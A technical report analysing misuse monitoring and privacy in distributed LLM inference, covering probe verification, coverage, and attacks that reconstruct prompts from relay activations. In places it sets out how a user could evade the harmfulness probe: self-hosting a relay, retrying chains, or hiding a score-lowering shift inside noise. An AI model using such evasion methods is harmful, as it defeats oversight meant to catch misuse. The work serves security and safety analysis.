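Referral is the best of these options where it is available. Where it isn't, keeping a short-lived count of alerts is easier to justify than stopping requests, at least until false alarms are much rarer.

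### Could a network check that relays run the probe?

Since relay operators have little reason to run a probe, a network could make it a condition of taking part. But a relay that skips the probe sends on the same vectors as one that runs it, so the network would need other evidence that the probe ran.

VeriLLM checks that nodes run their layers correctly. Nodes leave a deposit, which they lose if the system catches them cheating. For each group of layers, the scheduler randomly picks one node to do the work and several to verify it. The check then has four steps:

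1. The working node signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the vectors it passes on, and the scheduler stores the vectors.
2. After the answer is complete, each verifier receives the vectors that went into those layers and reruns the layers on all the tokens together.
3. The verifier publishes a fingerprint of its own result before it learns which numbers it will have to reveal.
4. It reveals numbers at randomly chosen positions, which shows whether it did the work.

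Different graphics cards round numbers differently, so the comparison allows small discrepancies. With the chosen limits, it detected 99.85% of simulated cheating and wrongly rejected 1.9% of honest runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% of the original computation, since verifiers don't have to generate the answer one token at a time. However, verification took 3.5% of the time per request in their timing test, which used a model with 7 billion parameters and ten machines on a fast local network.

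This proves that a node passed on the right vectors for the inputs it received, but nothing about a probe, because a probe reads the vectors without changing them.

The scheme could be extended, though, by having B sign its probe scores as well as its output. A verifier that reruns layers 21 to 40 also recomputes the output of layer 30, so it could run the same probe and compare scores. It should compare scores instead of alerts, because rounding could put the scores from two honest machines on opposite sides of the threshold. If the network audited 1% of conversations at random, a node that never ran the probe would have a 95% chance of being audited at least once within 300 conversations.

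The main drawback is that every verifier needs the probe's weights. In an open network, anyone can become a verifier, so attackers could get a copy and practise evading the probe. The scheduler would also hold activations from every conversation, which is a lot of sensitive data to collect to check a safety measure.

Secret tests would avoid both problems. In PlanetServe, where each node runs a complete model, a committee sends disguised test prompts and uses its own copy of the model to check how plausible the answers are. Nodes that score poorly lose their trusted status. A layer-split network could send harmful test prompts down the chain and count how many each relay reports. A probe with 80% recall would miss five harmful prompts in a row only 0.03% of the time if its errors were independent. The tests would have to include harmless prompts too, or a relay could pass by flagging everything.

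### Proof from sealed hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs a program without letting the machine's owner alter it. The hardware then signs a statement identifying the program that ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used these signed statements to prove that an AI agent's answer had gone through a particular safety filter. Running the agent and filter this way took 25% to 38% longer, and each signed statement took another tenth of a second.

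The proof shows whether the filter ran, but not how well it works. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. They warn developers against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety.

*KNOX* (2026) extends the idea by having hardware sign a statement that an agent's action went ahead only if the check allowed it. Similarly, a relay could release its output from the sealed area only if the probe's score was low enough.

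B's operator could still cheat by giving the sealed probe harmless vectors and processing the real ones elsewhere. To prevent this, the signed statement would have to include a fingerprint of the incoming vectors that matches the one the previous machine signed. VeriLLM already has nodes sign such fingerprints, so combining the two systems could work. The model's layers would probably have to run in the sealed area too, because the probe reads a vector from the middle of B's work. Fang and colleagues use data-centre cards such as NVIDIA's H100 for this, and few volunteers own one.

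Secret tests look more practical for a volunteer network than either kind of proof. They need no special hardware or archive of activations, and they also test whether the probe detects anything.

### How much traffic would the relays cover?

Suppose each chain has two relays at a useful depth, B and C, and a share p of such relays run the probe. If the network assigns relays at random, the chance that at least one of the two screens a request is:

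coverage = 1 − (1 − p)²

The table uses Iris's 80.2% recall and assumes that B and C miss the same conversations. The last column applies to someone who can recognise an unscreened chain and tries up to five chains.

| Relays taking part | Requests screened | Harmful conversations flagged | Chance of finding an unscreened chain in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 15% | over 99% |
| 25% | 44% | 35% | 98% |
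| 50% | 75% | 60% | 76% |
| 90% | 99% | 79% | 5% |

If half of the relays ran the check, they would flag most harmful conversations from people who aren't trying to avoid it. Nearly all relays would have to run it to catch people who try again. Actual detection rates would probably be lower, because chains favour faster machines and recall falls on unfamiliar traffic.

Coverage also depends on which relays take part. Suppose five machines offer B's layers and another five offer C's. If five of these ten take part at random, the network screens about three quarters of requests. If the five are all the machines that offer B's layers, it screens every request, because every chain must pass through one of them. A network with few participants should therefore concentrate them on one group of layers to get good coverage.

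Users who choose their own servers can get around even this. Petals allows anyone to host layers, so a user could add a sixth machine with layers 21 to 40 and route requests through it. These layers take about 35 GB at two bytes per parameter, or about 9 GB with heavy compression. Random assignment by a scheduler would make this harder, but it would require a coordinator with much more control than Petals has.

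### People who don't need the network

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it alone. Their requests never pass through a relay, so relay monitoring can detect harmful requests only from people who depend on the network.

Running a large model doesn't always take much hardware. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Llama 2 70B takes up about 35 GB and fits on two high-end gaming cards. Larger models need a server, but people can rent one. The problem extends to models with serious cyber capabilities. Kimi K3's developer planned to release the model's weights by 27 July 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes.

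People who are willing to wait can run a large model with less hardware. Borzunov and colleagues calculated that one graphics card could run OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, by loading its layers from the computer's ordinary memory as needed. Each token would take at least 11 seconds. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about an hour and a half, which is unlikely to deter someone who wants a single set of instructions. An agent that needed to write 18,000 tokens to break into a company's network would take more than two days. Relay monitoring is therefore most likely to affect people who want long agent sessions from a large model and can't afford, or don't want, to rent their own machine.

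## How much of the prompt a relay can reconstruct

The operator of relay B, which runs layers 21 to 40 of Llama 2 70B, can probably recover almost every word of a prompt from the activations B receives. This takes some computing time and the public weights of layers 1 to 20. Qu and colleagues recovered 93% of the tokens from activations taken after 60 of the same model's 80 layers. On smaller models, other researchers have recovered whole prompts without error.

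### Why different prompts give different activations

Some of a model's operations discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales long and short vectors to a standard size. It would be reasonable to expect that after twenty or forty layers, many different prompts end up with the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. If r(s) is the vector at the last token of prompt s after the final layer, then:

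if s ≠ s′, then r(s) ≠ r(s′), with probability 1

A function with this property is called injective. The probability refers to the random numbers that the model's weights start from, and the theorem holds under these conditions:

- The model is a transformer in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with at least one attention head per layer.
- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
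- Every operation is real-analytic, which means very smooth, with no corners or jumps.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a line drawn on paper has no area. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, for instance by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the vectors coincide. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that a training step can stretch and bend the space of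 weights but can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any, so the probability is still zero after training.

The result also applies to relays. The final vector is computed from the activations at layer 20, so two prompts with identical activations there would also have identical final vectors.

It is possible to build a model that breaks the rule by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Ordinary training wouldn't produce this.

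The theorem guarantees that the vectors differ, but not that they differ by enough to be useful, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances between them. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for counting two vectors as identical. In Llama-3.1-70B, the closest pair was 0.005 apart after the first layer, 0.465 halfway through and 3.975 at the end. Activations generally get larger with depth, which may account for some of the growth, but there is no sign that prompts merge in the middle of the model.

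### Trying one token at a time

Even if only one prompt fits the activations, an attacker still has to find it. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible prompts of ten tokens, which is far too many to try them all.

Nobody has to, because each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it. B's operator can recover the prompt from left to right:

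1. Run each of the 32,000 tokens through layers 1 to 20 as a one-token prompt.
2. Compare the results with the first vector B received, and keep the token that matches.
3. Add each of the 32,000 tokens after that one, run the layers again and compare the results with B's second vector.
4. Continue until every vector has a token.

Recovering a prompt of N tokens one token at a time takes at most N × V trials, where V is the vocabulary size, instead of up to V^N. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is at most 320,000 trials. Each trial requires about 35 billion operations if the operator stores the attention keys and values for the tokens already found. A graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second could do all the trials in 28 seconds.

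Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) tested this method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, later published as *Hidden No More*. To allow for rounding differences between graphics cards, they accepted a token if its vector was within a small distance of the target, which they tuned on 50 other prompts. They also used a language model to rank the candidates by how likely each was to come next. This cut the average number of trials per token from half the vocabulary to about 100.

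The attack was tested on activations from six depths, using 1,000 web texts cut to at most 50 tokens. For Gemma, it recovered every text perfectly at every depth tested, including the last of the model's 26 layers. For Llama, which has 32 layers, it recovered all of the texts up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. A smaller test on prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results. Recovering 50 tokens usually took about two minutes.

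The few errors came from the shortcut. When a text contained something unexpected, such as a stray line break or an accidentally repeated word, the language model sometimes ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the wrong token's vector was close enough to be accepted. Checking the whole vocabulary would avoid these errors but take longer.

Nikolaou and colleagues developed a similar search, called SIPIT, that uses gradients to decide which tokens to try next. A gradient shows how to change an input vector to bring the resulting activations closer to the target. They tested SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens with GPT-2 Small. It recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 65 minutes when they tried tokens in random order. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense and should also work on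 passwords and account numbers, which a language model can't predict.

Recovery took longer on larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT took about nine minutes to recover a ten-token prompt, although it still made no errors and tried only 0.21% of the vocabulary per token. On prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. Each trial takes longer at deeper layers, but the search seems to require fewer trials.

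### What rounding changes

The injectivity theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers store each number in an activation vector in one or two bytes, so two different prompts could in principle produce the same vector. A vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers has 131,072 bits, and identifying a token from a 32,000-token vocabulary takes up to 15 bits. One vector therefore has enough bits to distinguish all prompts of up to about 8,700 tokens, but not all longer ones.

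This limit doesn't protect users, because a relay receives a vector for every token. Once the relay knows the earlier tokens, it only has to use each vector to identify one token out of 32,000.

When Nikolaou and colleagues compressed models' weights to four or eight bits per number, they found no two prompts that produced the same activations, and the activations of the closest pairs ended up further apart. However, compressing the weights differs from compressing the activations that machines send each other. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still recovers the prompt from activations with errors if the error in each vector is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

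That is a worst-case guarantee, and rounding errors should usually do much less harm. If rounding changes each of the 8,192 numbers by about ε at random, the total error has a length of about 90ε (√8,192 ≈ 90). But the error can only cause a mistake if it moves the vector towards a wrong candidate, and its component in any one direction is typically about ε. The one-byte compression that Petals uses should therefore rarely confuse a full search, except where a few very large activations make the rounding coarse.

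Qu and colleagues measured how compression affected their own attack, which doesn't try the whole vocabulary. The share of tokens they recovered fell from 88.4% to 78.9% when activations were compressed to eight bits, and to 28.9% at four bits. But their eight-bit compression also damaged the model's answers, raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 4.8 to 10.2. Petals' developers found that their own eight-bit method had no noticeable effect on the text, so it presumably adds less error and gives less protection.

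### Adjusting vectors until they match

Another family of attacks tries to recover the prompt by optimisation. The attacker starts with arbitrary input vectors, runs them through the known layers and measures how far the result is from the activations the relay received. Gradient descent then adjusts all the input vectors together, over thousands of steps, to reduce this distance. Finally, the attacker replaces each vector with a nearby token.

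The main difficulty is that many input vectors produce almost the right activations without resembling any word. Qu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps each vector close to a real token. Their attack minimises:

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ × Σ min ‖v(i) − E(t)‖²

F is the set of layers before the relay, A is the activations the relay received, and v(i) is the trial vector at position i. E(t) is the embedding of token t, and the minimum is over all tokens in the vocabulary. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

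They also improved the final step. For each position, they collected the ten tokens closest to the trial vector and the ten that a small language model ranked as most likely to come next. They ran each candidate through the real layers and kept the one whose activations matched best.

They tested both improvements on airline reviews with Llama-65B, a model with 80 layers. These are the shares of tokens recovered from the activations after layer 60:

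| | Take the nearest token | Check up to twenty candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| With penalty | 54.9% | 88.4% |

The best earlier method adapted to this task recovered 22.8%. It used a trained model to write out the text, but gave that model the activations only at the start, so its errors built up as the text got longer.

The right token was among the candidates 89.5% of the time, and when it was, the attack picked it in 99.2% of cases. Nearly all the errors therefore occurred because the short list of candidates omitted the right token, and very few because tokens had activations too similar to distinguish. With the whole vocabulary as candidates, this step becomes the token-by-token search.

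Qu and colleagues also tested each position in a four-machine split, and these match B, C and D in the Llama 2 example:

| Machine | Layers the attacker has to undo | Tokens recovered | Names and key terms fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| C | 40 | 90.5% | 68.8% |
| D | 60 | 88.4% | 66.1% |

The attack gets slightly worse with depth, but D still recovers most of the text. In one example, nearly all of a long review was correct apart from the opening sentence, where the flight number JP650 came out as "pp250".

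The figures for names may be lower simply because a name often consists of several tokens and counts only if all of them are right. If the attack gets each token right 88.4% of the time, independently, it recovers a three-token name 69% of the time, close to the measured 66%. On medical records and court cases, the attack recovered more than 95% of names and key terms.

The attack also recovered 88.9% of tokens from OPT-66B, so a model that the injectivity theorem doesn't cover can still leak its prompts. The theorem doesn't cover OPT-66B because the model's activation function, ReLU, has a corner and so doesn't meet the smoothness condition.

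### Longer prompts and deeper layers

Companies often use prompts of thousands of tokens, which are a harder test. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens from layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the prompt's tokens that appear in the reconstruction with the share of the reconstruction's tokens that appear in the prompt. Across the 25 longest prompts in each of two sets of medical and mental health questions, their best settings reached F1 scores of 96.7 and 97.9.

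They found that adjusting the input vectors directly works only near the start of the model. By layer 8, gradients had grown to around 10¹², far too large for stable adjustments. For deeper layers, they described each token's vector as a mixture of 4,096 fixed directions and adjusted the amount of each, which kept the gradients manageable.

Most errors were close to the original words. For example, the attack recovered "boyfriend" instead of "friend" because the two have similar embeddings. Other errors were stray words in Russian or Korean, which make the text harder to read but often leave the meaning clear.

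Accuracy depended on depth much more than in Qu and colleagues' tests. These results are for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens on Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers:

| Layer | What the attack adjusts | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Vectors | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Vectors | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| 8 | Mixtures | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Mixtures | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Mixtures | 75.3 | 27.4% |
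| 32 | Mixtures | 56.0 | 4.0% |

The decline at deeper layers mostly reflects the difficulty of optimising through many layers, and is not evidence that deep activations contain less of the prompt. Layer 24 gave a higher F1 than layer 16, even though it was computed entirely from layer 16 and so cannot contain more information about the prompt. Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.7% of texts perfectly from layer 26 of a similar model.

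Model size doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. Dong and colleagues' attack scored 88.3 on mental health questions with Llama-3.3-70B, though it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Where gradient-based recovery fails

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, examined which words gradient-based recovery gets wrong, using ten-token prompts and the last layer of GPT-2 Small. At each position in turn, their method adjusts a trial vector until the activations match, then checks the nearest tokens in order of distance and accepts the first that reproduces the target activations.

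Reconstruction improved greatly when the search checked more candidate tokens and ran more adjustment steps. With up to 2,000 candidates and 1,000 steps, the search recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and 2,000 steps, it recovered 97.5%. A faster setting, with 100 candidates and 600 steps, recovered 35% of web texts and only 10% of Wikipedia sentences.

Most of the tokens that the method failed to recover were common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. These tokens have very similar embeddings, so a slightly inaccurate trial vector ends up closer to the wrong token's embedding. Proper names, technical terms and digits have more distinctive embeddings, and the method recovered them almost perfectly. The errors therefore do little to protect privacy, because a reader can easily fill in a missing "the", and the method recovers nearly all the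 surnames that would be hard to guess.

An attacker can also tell whether the recovery worked. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through the model, the error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ until the first wrong token, then jumped. By the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude higher. B's operator could therefore locate a mistake and try other tokens there without knowing the original text.

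The method took 15 to 31 seconds per token in its two more accurate settings. SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token on the same kind of prompt and made no errors, so someone who only wants the text would have no reason to use the slower method. The slower method's failures show the limits of one search method, and users can't rely on them for protection.

### Reading activations without the weights

An attacker without the weights can train a separate model to translate activations into text, using examples of texts and the activations they produce. These examples are easy to get in an open network such as Petals, because the attacker can submit ordinary text as a client and record the activations that arrive at their own server.

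Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, reconstructed prompts from activations on a local Petals network. They noticed that although each vector reflects all the earlier tokens, the current token has by far the most influence. Vectors for "which", for instance, cluster together whatever comes before the word. The attack can therefore classify each vector separately, with one possible answer for every token in the vocabulary. Their classifier was a small six-layer network.

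When the training texts resembled the prompts under attack, the classifier recovered more than 90% of tokens at every depth tested. About 200 examples of each token were enough. It did worse on unfamiliar text. At layer 32 of GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of tokens from other Wikipedia passages but only 61% from a set of questions. About a quarter of the tokens in the questions had never appeared in its training data. Luo and colleagues solved this by placing each missing token at the end of many random sequences and adding the resulting vectors to the training set, which took about 30 times as many queries.

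They then tested the improved classifier on prompts containing personal details such as names and dates:

| Model | Entering layer 2 | About halfway | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) | 97.4% | 84.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2 (1.2 billion) | 92.1% | 89.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2 (0.8 billion) | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% |

Accuracy falls with depth because the clusters spread out and start to overlap. The drop is larger when the attacker can submit only a little text. With about one example per token, choosing the nearest cluster identified 77% of tokens at layer 2 of GPT-2 and 11% at layer 30. A version that used a language model to fill in the gaps recovered more than half of the tokens in early layers, but it also did poorly in late ones.

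Dong and colleagues trained a translator that reads the whole sequence of activations and writes out the prompt. It scored an F1 of 96.9 on short instructions similar to its training data. On Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 90.8 on mental health questions, but the same translator scored only 60.4 on programming questions, which were rare in its training data. Unlike optimisation, which leaves odd words in the text, a translator writes fluently but can leave out whole sentences, so the operator might not notice that the most important part is missing.

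A classifier like that of Luo and colleagues would take little compute to run. For Llama 2 70B, a six-layer network with 4,096 units per layer would have about 230 million weights and need about 0.5 billion operations per token, a little over 1% of the arithmetic that B already does. With open weights, B's operator could also create all the training examples privately, without sending queries through the network. The tests covered only small models, so accuracy on a 70-billion-parameter model could be different, but the classifier would need little enough compute to run on every prompt that passes through B.

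### The answer, and partial access

The same methods recover the model's answer, which also reaches B as vectors. This should be even easier, because B's operator can run layers 41 to 80 on B's own output to get the model's probabilities for the next token. D picks the token from these same probabilities, so the right one will usually be among the first few candidates. The operator can then confirm which one it was from the next vector to arrive.

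*From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes an attack for a harder case, in which the user's device keeps both ends of the model private. A server in the middle approximates the missing final layers to get a rough version of the answer. This version contains mistakes because the approximation is imperfect and the real system picks tokens partly at random. The attack then refines its estimates of the prompt and the answer together.

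An attacker may not need complete activations either. Some newer models keep a running memory, called a recurrent state, in place of keys and values for every token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested how much a small sample of a Granite model's recurrent state reveals. With 8,192 randomly chosen numbers, or 0.149% of the state, an attacker could identify a private condition mentioned earlier in the conversation 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% by guessing. Identifying a condition is much less than recovering the text, but the result suggests that a relay that deletes nearly all its data could still hold private facts.

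### Do private adapters or secret weights help?

If a client uses private LoRA adapters, B doesn't know the adapters for layers 1 to 20. Qu and colleagues handled this by estimating the prompt with their current guess for the adapters, adjusting that guess to fit the estimated prompt, and repeating this five times. Private adapters gave very little protection against this method, which recovered 85% of tokens from an adapted model with 65 billion parameters and about 90% from two with 30 billion each.

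Dong and colleagues had much less success when they didn't have the target model's exact weights. They attacked a medical version of Llama-3 and the updated Llama-3.1, starting from the original Llama-3 weights. Even after training a copy to imitate the target's activations, they reached F1 scores of only 43 and 31 on mental health questions, compared with over 90 when they had the target's weights.

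The two results are hard to compare. Dong and colleagues may have tested models that differed more from their originals, since Llama-3.1 had substantial extra training. Their attack also converts each vector to the nearest token without checking the alternatives against the activations, so it is more sensitive to small errors. A private adapter may therefore protect a user only against this weaker method.

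Petals clients can put learned vectors in front of a prompt. These vectors would interfere with a token-by-token search, because the search would find no match at the first position and would then lack the context it needs for the rest. The operator would have to estimate the vectors first, perhaps by optimisation. The vectors would probably interfere less with a classifier that looks mainly at the current token.

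If the whole model were kept secret, the operator couldn't run the search, but could still train a translator if anyone can submit text. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, Ritual's account of the token search, mentions extensions to two systems that keep the weights closed. Thomas and several of the co-authors work at Ritual.

The prompt is best hidden when the client runs the first layers privately and lets nobody else use them. B's operator then has neither the weights of those layers nor a way to produce matching pairs of text and activations. The operator might still get some pairs by guessing text, such as the standard instructions an app puts at the start of every conversation. But the client needs a substantially modified model of their own, and most people use a volunteer network to run a public one.

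### Which relays can read prompts, and at what cost

If the model is public, every relay in the four-machine example can recover the prompt. A relay's depth in the model mainly affects how long this takes. The table gives the time for an exhaustive token search on a card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. It leaves out the work of attending to earlier tokens, so real searches would take somewhat longer.

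| Machine | Weights needed | Ten-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 47 minutes |
| C | 70 GB | 56 seconds | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| D | 105 GB | 1 minute 24 seconds | 2 hours 20 minutes |

A volunteer with one gaming GPU would need to rent a larger machine or load the layers a few at a time. Neither is a serious obstacle, because the volunteer can save the activations and work on them later. Ranking the candidates by likelihood would cut the arithmetic more than a hundredfold, although the GPU would run less efficiently because it would test fewer candidates at once.

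At these prices, an operator could easily read one person's conversations but would struggle to search all the traffic exhaustively. A trained classifier removes that limit. The operator could also combine the methods, using the classifier to guess each token and the public weights to check the guess. If the guesses are usually right, checking them takes about as much computation as machine A's original work.

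Splitting a model across a long chain of small machines does little to stop a relay from reconstructing the prompt. In Qu and colleagues' test, the last of five machines received activations that had passed through 64 of 80 layers and still recovered 87.5% of tokens. The attack also needs only one dishonest relay, so users of a longer chain have to trust more strangers.

On an open-weight model, withholding the text from a relay doesn't keep it private. It stops an operator from reading prompts by accident and makes snooping take some effort, but an operator who can train a harmfulness probe already has most of what they need to recover the text.

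Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a system that stores or transmits activations is handling the user's exact words, and should have the same data protection duties as one that handles the text. They contrast this with the view of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who in 2024 doubted that a model's weights contain personal data. That view concerns traces of training data in the weights. Activations are a much clearer case because they come directly from one user's prompt. A relay that saves activations to investigate its alerts, or a network that saves them to check that nodes did their work, is in effect keeping a copy of its users' conversations.

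## Hiding the activations and what that does to a probe

Users who don't want relays to read their prompts can try to change what the relays receive. Researchers have tested noise, rounding, encryption, shuffling, dividing the tokens among several machines, and sealed hardware. A misuse probe uses the same activations an attacker would, so each of these protections could also prevent the probe from detecting misuse.

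The model limits how much a protection can hide if the relay still computes on visible numbers. Dong and colleagues tested four such protections and concluded that the basic difficulty is that later layers need meaningful values. In the four-machine split of Llama 2 70B, machines C and D can give a good answer only if B's output still distinguishes a request for malware from one for help with a spreadsheet.

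The argument is weaker for the exact text, because a model could in principle answer from the meaning of a request without keeping the words. But models often need the words, for example to translate a letter or correct spelling, and nobody trained Llama 2 to discard them. So a protection that preserves the answer should preserve the evidence of harm, and will often preserve the text too.

### Adding noise

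Qu and colleagues had each machine add Gaussian noise to its activations before sending them on. The table compares this with their results for rounding. The attacker was again the last of four machines running Llama-65B. A lower perplexity means better text.

| Protection | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Noise of size 1 | 79.5% | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9% | 10.2 |
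| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9% | 28.3 |

Noise of size 1 nearly tripled the perplexity but hid only about nine more tokens in every hundred. Noise of size 0.1 hid less than one more per hundred. B would probably recover more tokens than this attacker did, because B receives activations with only A's noise added, while the noise from every machine that sends activations degrades the answer.

Dong and colleagues added noise earlier, to the token embeddings of Llama-3-8B, and attacked the activations at layer 16 with their trained translator. They measured the damage to the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Noise of size 0.005 had almost no effect on the exam score or the attack. At 0.01, the exam score fell below 40%, but the attack worked almost as well as before. At 0.05, the attack failed, but the exam score also fell to about the level of guessing.

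In both experiments, the model's answers deteriorated before the reconstruction did. Some attacks are more fragile. Dong and colleagues' own optimisation attack, for example, failed at every level of privacy noise they tried. A developer who tested a protection only against that attack would wrongly conclude that it works. Thomas and colleagues report that their token-by-token search still works against noise-based defences.

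A probe should tolerate noise fairly well, because it can average over tokens. If e is the noise added to a vector x, a linear probe's score becomes:

w·(x + e) + b = s + w·e

Adding noise of size σ to each activation value typically changes the probe's score by σ‖w‖. Suppose that change is 3, the threshold is +2, and without noise harmful tokens score +5 and harmless ones score −1. About 16% of single tokens are then misclassified. Averaging over ten tokens reduces the typical change to 0.95, and only 0.08% of ten-token windows are misclassified. An attacker benefits less from averaging because they have to identify each token separately.

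That 0.08% still matters if the probe uses the highest-scoring window in a long text. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a hundred separate windows, which gives it at least a 7.5% chance of a false alarm. The operator would need longer windows or a higher threshold, and should train the probe on noisy activations.

A user who wants to evade the probe can also hide a deliberate change in the noise, because the user runs machine A and so chooses the noise. In this example, moving a harmful token's vector by 2σ in the direction opposite the probe's weights lowers its score from +5 to −1. Random noise across 8,192 numbers has a total length of about 90σ, 45 times the length of that change, so the relay can't easily tell the change from noise added only to hide the activations. To find the right direction, the user would have to know the probe's weights or train a similar probe on public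 data.

### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from noisy data. In its strictest form, it covers the whole prompt, so the probability of any given result can differ by a factor of at most e^ε between any two prompts. The designer chooses ε, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

This limit applies to everything that anyone computes from the noisy activations, including the probe's alerts and the model's answer. It follows that:

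recall ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

chance of identifying one of M equally likely requests ≤ e^ε / M

Iris, Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe, achieved a recall of 80.2% and a false positive rate of 0.98% at its stricter setting. A probe can match that only if e^ε is at least 82, which means ε is at least 4.4. At ε = 4.4, anyone guessing which of 1,000 equally likely requests the user made would be right at most 8.2% of the time. The same limit applies to the machines that produce the answer, so they would usually answer the wrong question.

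Separating harmful requests from harmless ones takes much less information than answering a thousand different questions, so any ε small enough to rule out a probe as good as Iris is already too small for the model to be useful. At a larger ε, the privacy guarantee no longer rules out such a probe, though the probe may still not work.

Dong and colleagues needed an enormous ε to keep the model working. They capped the activations at 200 and added Laplace noise, a standard choice for differential privacy. At ε = 5,000, the exam score fell slightly and the attack worked as well as before. The privacy guarantee is meaningless at that setting because e^5,000 has more than 2,000 digits. With much more noise, the model became almost useless, but the attacker could still recover some of the meaning.

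Users can also apply noise to the words themselves. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), which compares eight ways of protecting requests, describes replacing each eligible word with a similar one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), or about 1.8% at the default of ε = 4. The guarantee here covers single words. Replacing so few words is unlikely to affect a probe much, but a relay that reconstructs the prompt still gets nearly all the original words.

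### Rounding numbers or leaving them out

Of the protections Qu and colleagues tested, only rounding activations to 4 bits hid most of the text. The share of names and key terms that the attack recovered in full fell from 66.1% to 0.6%. But perplexity rose almost sixfold, and the participants couldn't retrain the model to cope with the rounding because each controls only some of the layers.

With evenly spaced values, 4 bits leave only 15 levels instead of 255, so any number smaller than a fourteenth of the largest in its group rounds to zero. A few very large activations can therefore cause most of the others to round to zero.

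The typical error from rounding activations to 4 bits is about 18 times that from rounding to 8 bits. Averaging over tokens reduces this error less than it reduces random noise, because a number that is small in every token rounds to zero every time. A probe trained on rounded activations could learn to rely on the larger numbers, but nobody seems to have measured how well this works at 4 bits.

Dong and colleagues found that rounding the model's weights instead of its activations offered almost no protection. The attack worked almost as well with 8-bit and 4-bit weights as with the original ones. The exam showed no loss at 8 bits and only a slight one at 4 bits. The relay still receives precise activations, though from a slightly altered model, so a probe trained on that model should work normally.

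They also tried dropout, which sets a random share p of the numbers to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. This leaves a linear probe's score unchanged on average but adds random error. When p was 0.7 or higher, the model's exam score was close to what guessing would give, but the reconstructed text still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the original.

The reconstruction was probably worse than that score suggests. In the same researchers' attacks on modified models, texts with similarity scores of 72 and 77 had token F1 scores of only 43 and 30. An attacker facing heavy dropout therefore probably learns the subject and some of the words. This is still a privacy problem, and it suggests a probe could detect a dangerous subject even when the model can no longer answer questions, though detecting intent could be harder.

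Dong and colleagues suspect that prompts are easy to recover partly because every layer has the same width. They suggest that varying the width might make a model lose more of the exact input. Such a model could work very well for a monitor if it kept a prompt's meaning but lost its wording, but someone would have to train it from scratch. The layers might also have to be extremely narrow. Even a layer with 1% of Llama 2 70B's width would have about 1,300 bits per token, and identifying a token takes at most 15.

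### Computing on hidden numbers

Encryption and secret sharing can protect privacy without making answers less useful, because a relay can do its part of the computation without holding meaningful values. In homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the input, the relay computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the result. *LLM-Redactor* puts the overhead at 10,000 to 100,000 times ordinary computation. If a network that produces six tokens per second slowed down by that much, a 500-token answer would take about ten days to three months.

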